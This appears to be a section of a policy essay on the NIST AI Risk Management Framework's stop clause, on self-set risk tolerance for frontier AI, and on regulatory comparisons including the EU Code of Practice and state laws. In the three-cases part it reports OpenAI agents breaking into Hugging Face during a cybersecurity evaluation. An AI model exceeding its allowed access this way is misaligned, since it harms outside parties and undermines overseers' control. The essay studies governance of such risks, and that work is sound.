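### Three cases

The stop clause can be tested on real decisions without assuming that the companies followed the framework. In 2023 the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* compared OpenAI's preparations for releasing GPT-4, its most advanced model at the time, with NIST's four functions, and stated that it was not claiming OpenAI had applied the framework.

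Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for failures, then used human feedback to train the model to avoid many of them. OpenAI documented the failures that remained, including one in which GPT-4 agreed to write a program that calculated attractiveness from gender and race. It released the model with these failures, even though the Alignment Research Center, which had tested the model for dangerous emergent abilities, called the testing so far "insufficient".

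The framework cannot settle whether that was wrong, because none of NIST's three examples clearly applied and there was no agreed limit on the remaining risk. The Federation of American Scientists reached a similar conclusion, asking what "failure costs" would be too high and how anyone could state the intended purpose of a model with so many uses. The complaint about testing is still relevant to the decision, because weak tests widen the range of error in the risk estimate, and a developer that relied on the upper bound of that range would have had more reason to wait.

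An incident in July 2026 fits the clause better. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the evaluator METR (August 2026), describes how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Harm was actually occurring, although it is debatable whether it was "severe". The break-in happened during testing, so a company that applied the clause only to released products would have missed it.

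OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). If that description is right, the case for stopping does not depend on how much damage the agents did, because a warning shot is evidence that something worse could follow. OpenAI later said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026). Slower releases are compatible with the clause only if OpenAI also halted any system whose risk was unacceptable, and neither remark shows whether it did.

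Anthropic acted without an incident prompting it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Smaller-scale research continues.

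These measures affect both development and deployment, as the clause does, but they are narrower than a full stop. The release pause ends when a condition is met, much as NIST recommends, though "improve" is as vague as "sufficiently managed" unless Anthropic sets a target for the filters. The training delay has a minimum length and is expected to end in January. Outsiders can check a date more easily than a condition, but the date may arrive before the security work is finished.

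*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is a reason to doubt its effect on the wider race, but the delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix weaknesses in its own systems. The release pause does not remove the risks of using a model inside the company, and Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

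## Whether self-set tolerance is adequate for frontier AI

For most AI systems, it is reasonable to let the organization choose its own risk tolerance. If a warehouse sets a careless limit for its scheduling software, the warehouse bears most of the consequences. Letting developers choose is less reasonable for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the worst outcomes would fall mainly on people who had no say in the limit, and several developers are taking such risks at once.

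### The case for leaving the choice to organizations

Acceptable risk depends on how an AI system is used, and NIST wrote one framework for every sector. To set a numerical limit for each use, NIST would have had to write hundreds, many in fields where other agencies already had the authority to set their own.

Methods for measuring AI risk are also immature. A risk limit of 1 in 1,000,000 a year achieves little if no test can distinguish that level of risk from 1 in 1,000, and a developer could claim to meet the limit by choosing a low estimate.

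Even the UC Berkeley researchers, who were worried about catastrophic risk, agreed with NIST in their September 2022 letter that the framework should not prescribe a risk tolerance, because the specifics depend on context, including regulation. They also asked NIST to keep the stop clause. These positions are compatible because organizations can judge ordinary risks for themselves while a few extreme situations are unacceptable for everyone. But this only works if developers recognize those situations and have enough reason to stop.

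### The firm that gains sets the limit

In its comment on the August 2022 draft, the ACLU (2022), a US civil liberties group, called it "unrealistic" to expect profit-seeking companies to decide voluntarily whether to give up a tool they had invested in. A developer that proceeds collects the revenue, while bankruptcy limits its losses however much harm it does to others.

The incentive may also distort the estimate of risk. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that an honest figure for total risk would discourage investors and lead policymakers to ask whether frontier developers should exist at all. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, but the views are their own. They suspect developers' motives but offer no proof. Estimates can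 also be distorted without bad faith. An essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that ordinary corporate routines can filter out the information about risk that regulators want firms to notice.

One reply is that companies do sometimes stop. The ACLU itself gave two examples: Amazon scrapped a hiring program that was biased against women, and Microsoft withdrew public access to image-analysis features that inferred people's emotions and gender. But Amazon's program was also inefficient, and neither product was central to its company. Anthropic's training delay in 2026 is better evidence because it affects the company's main business, though a delay is a much smaller loss than abandoning a model.

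The Knight essay reports that some scholars see assessment by the firms themselves as the only realistic strategy, since governments have less knowledge and fewer resources. That is a good argument for having developers run the tests, but a weaker one for letting them choose the limit. A developer's engineers may have the technical skill to estimate how much a model would help someone build a weapon, but how much of that danger the public should bear is not a technical question, and they have no special authority to decide it.

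### Nobody has to check

NIST does not inspect anyone's risk tolerance. The ACLU argued that without a regulator or a binding agreement with a third party, incentives would continue to favor profit. Because NIST's framework is voluntary, it could not provide either one.

In December 2023, Barrett and colleagues went further, calling for standards for general-purpose models that included criteria for unacceptable risk, laws making those standards mandatory, and regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them. They took OpenAI's recent leadership crisis as a sign that voluntary commitments are fragile when they depend on executives' support. Four of the six authors had signed the 2022 letter. They had not necessarily changed their minds, since one can believe that lawmakers rather than NIST should prescribe a limit.

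Criteria for how much risk a developer may accept matter as much as a legal mandate to use the framework. If Congress made the AI RMF compulsory as written, every developer would have to document a risk tolerance but could still set a very high one.

Publication is a milder remedy. The ACLU wanted organizations to publicly list the conditions that would make them abandon a project. California has moved in this direction with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Since January 1, 2026, the act has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

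Publishing a safety policy helps outsiders notice when a company weakens it, but does not prevent the company from doing so. Collman and colleagues compared versions of Anthropic's safety policy and found that by March 2025 the company had removed a commitment to plan its management and finances for a possible pause in training. It still promised to pause if it could not implement the required safeguards.

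A second California law, SB 813, provides for independent organizations to assess AI models starting January 1, 2027, according to the California State Senate. The assessments are voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline one.

### "Catastrophic" has no figure

The ACLU also asked how anyone would decide which risks were the "highest", a word NIST later dropped. NIST kept "catastrophic", which has the same problem because one developer might apply it to an accident that kills a thousand people and another only to the collapse of a country.

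Developers have not filled this gap. Collman and colleagues reviewed the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by March 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company considered acceptable or described a process for estimating that risk. The reviewers are not neutral, since they believe that building artificial superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, but a separate review by Stelling and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

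The omission matters because developers rely heavily on tests of dangerous capabilities, and a test can miss what it is looking for. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and its tests would detect that ability 80 percent of the time. If the tests never raise a false alarm and the model passes, the remaining chance is:

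(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%

A developer that treats the pass as proof of safety is in effect treating a 2.2 percent risk as zero. If its executives were shown the figure, they would at least have to decide whether that risk was acceptable.

Collman and colleagues argue that inviting criticism is much of the purpose of publishing risk estimates and stopping thresholds. They add that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds that would make it halt. The usual objection is that such figures are guesses and that publishing them would invite attack. The argument for publishing is stronger, provided the developer also publishes its uncertainty. An estimate of "between 0.1 and 5 percent" would show that the developer doesn't know whether it meets a 1 percent limit.

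California's SB 53 sets the size of a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It sets no probability threshold beyond a "foreseeable and material risk", so the developer still decides what probability is too high.

### How risk adds up across developers

Even careful developers with honest estimates can together create a risk that none of them would accept alone. Suppose ten developers each accept a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is:

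1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

| Illustrative case | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Ten developers, each accepting 1% | 9.6% |
| One of the ten stops | 8.6% |
| Ten developers, each accepting 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Nine accept 0.1%, one accepts 10% | 10.8% |

In the last case, nine strict developers can do little to reduce the combined risk if the tenth is reckless. Risk also accumulates over time. If the 1 percent is a yearly figure for each developer, the combined risk from ten developers reaches about 39 percent over five years.

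Real risks are not fully independent. If all ten models share a flaw that would make them fail together, the combined chance of a disaster is closer to 1 percent, but the disaster may be larger. Competition could raise the combined chance by leading each developer to accept more risk than it would without rivals.

Better self-assessment cannot solve this problem. NIST's reminder in MANAGE 1.4 to consider the sum of risks applies within one organization, and no developer is responsible for adding up the risks from all developers. The second row of the table helps explain why a company may continue while admitting the danger. If it stopped, it would lose its business and reduce the total risk by only about one percentage point. This is a real difficulty for the company, but it is a better argument for a common limit than for proceeding.

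### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Other dangerous industries seldom let operators set their own risk tolerance. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, covers nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In all four, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, companies must show that they meet the standard, and inspectors check.

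In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects operators to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large release of radioactivity below 1 in 1,000,000. The Federal Aviation Administration aims to keep critical system failures in aircraft below one per billion flight hours.

A regulator with figures like these can add up the risk across the whole industry, which AI developers cannot do. If 100 reactors, about as many as the US has, were all exactly at the limit, the chance of core damage in at least one of them would be about 1 percent a year, and the chance of a large release would be about 1 in 10,000 a year. If the regulator found either total too high, it could tighten the limit for every plant.

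The comparison with nuclear reactors has weak points. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure records of its pumps and valves, but no similar records exist for a new AI model. There is also no agreed unit for an AI risk limit. A limit might apply per model, per year or per million users, and each choice would allow a different total risk.

A regulator can oversee risk without first setting a numerical limit. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on such limits and requires operators to show that they have reduced risks until further reductions would cost far more than they were worth. It then judges the case for each plant. A regulator could ask the same of a frontier developer now, although it would need enough expertise to recognize a weak argument even when it is made confidently.

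AI being new is a poor reason to delay setting limits on its risks. Behrens and Özcan point out that several industries got limits late, often after a disaster. The United States, for example, passed its safety law for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed.

### Proposals for common thresholds

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two kinds of limit. A capability threshold describes something a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon. A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much. For example, it might cap how far a model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

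"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends setting risk thresholds first, using them to choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions. This is sensible when measurements are poor, because a developer has to explain why it set a capability threshold at a particular level. The paper also argues that regulators should ultimately define risk thresholds. The combined risk from all developers supports this view, since if ten models may each raise a risk by one percentage point, the total could rise by nearly ten percentage points.

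At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, UC Berkeley, 2025) proposes thresholds for some of the risks in eight categories, which range from chemical and biological weapons to deception and discrimination. It recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds because the harm could occur before complete data is available.

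Shared thresholds would make developers' policies easier to compare, but a developer that preferred its own threshold could still use it. Someone would also have to divide the total acceptable risk among developers. To keep the combined chance of disaster at 1 percent, ten developers could each be allowed about 0.1 percent, but adding an eleventh would mean a smaller share for everyone. Rival developers are unlikely to agree on these shares among themselves.

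### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union still lets providers set their own risk criteria but has added an official reviewer. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for models with "systemic risk". The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the Act requires all providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

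Under Commitment 4 of the code, the developer writes the acceptance criteria, but must justify them and add a safety margin. It normally defines tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and the tiers must be measurable. Signatories agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. NIST's stop clause has a similar scope but is only a recommendation.

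The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives the developer's safety framework and a report on each model. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. A developer in Europe therefore sets its own tolerance but has to justify it to outsiders.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents (Article 91) and evaluate a model itself (Article 92). It can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

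| Regime | Who sets the limit | Who checks | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | The organization | Nobody, unless the organization invites a review | None from NIST |
| California SB 53 | The developer, which publishes its framework | State attorney general | Fine for breaking its own framework |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer | AI Office | Fine, restriction or recall |
| US nuclear power | The regulator | The regulator | Loss of license |

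Neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. If a developer declares a 1 percent chance acceptable, the Commission can object, but only by arguing from general duties. Unlike any single developer, the AI Office sees many developers' criteria. It could add up their risks if the developers expressed them as probabilities, but the code allows tiers based on capabilities alone.

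### State laws that reward following the framework

Some US state legislatures have tried to encourage use of the AI RMF by giving it legal weight. Under Colorado's 2024 AI act, which has since been repealed, a company using AI for important decisions could have shown "reasonable care" through a risk management program consistent with NIST's framework (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

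Colorado never implemented the act containing that provision, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and its duties begin on January 1, 2027. Byte Back (2026) reports that the new law drops the risk management duties and replaces the old act's affirmative defense, which could defeat a claim even if the violation occurred. Companies instead get 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them.

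Texas has had a defense in force since January 1, 2026. Under section 552.105 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), a company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized AI risk framework, which presumably includes the AI RMF itself. Compliance alone is therefore not enough, although Fryc describes this as a defense for companies that comply with the framework.

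The Texas defense matters little for catastrophic risk. Most of the law's prohibitions require intent, as with the ban on deploying a system in order to discriminate unlawfully. A developer that carelessly releases a dangerous model may not have violated the law, so it would not need the defense. The attorney general also cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, whereas NIST's advice on stopping covers development too.

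Fryc reports that California and New York require frontier developers to disclose how they deal with outside standards, and that Montana passed a narrow law on AI in critical infrastructure. Courts can treat following NIST's framework as evidence of reasonable care even where no statute mentions it.

When companies set their own risk tolerance, a defense based on following the framework mainly rewards good procedure. Suppose one firm tolerates a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of a fatal accident and another tolerates 1 in 100. If both document their limits and test their systems, both can claim to have followed the NIST framework, although the second accepts 10,000 times as much risk. The procedure still has value, and the Texas rule gives companies a reason to look for their own violations.

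A strict limit can become a legal disadvantage. If both firms' systems turn out to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident, there is written proof that the first broke its own policy, while the second is within its tolerance. California's SB 53 creates a similar incentive to promise less, because it penalizes large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks.

Courts can partly correct this by asking whether the firm acted reasonably, not only whether it followed a procedure. Fryc cites *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler*, a 2008 Tennessee case, as one where following industry standards did not protect a company that knew of a remaining risk and neither warned of it nor fixed it. Legislatures could apply the same test by limiting the defense to firms whose tolerance was reasonable for the people exposed to the risk.
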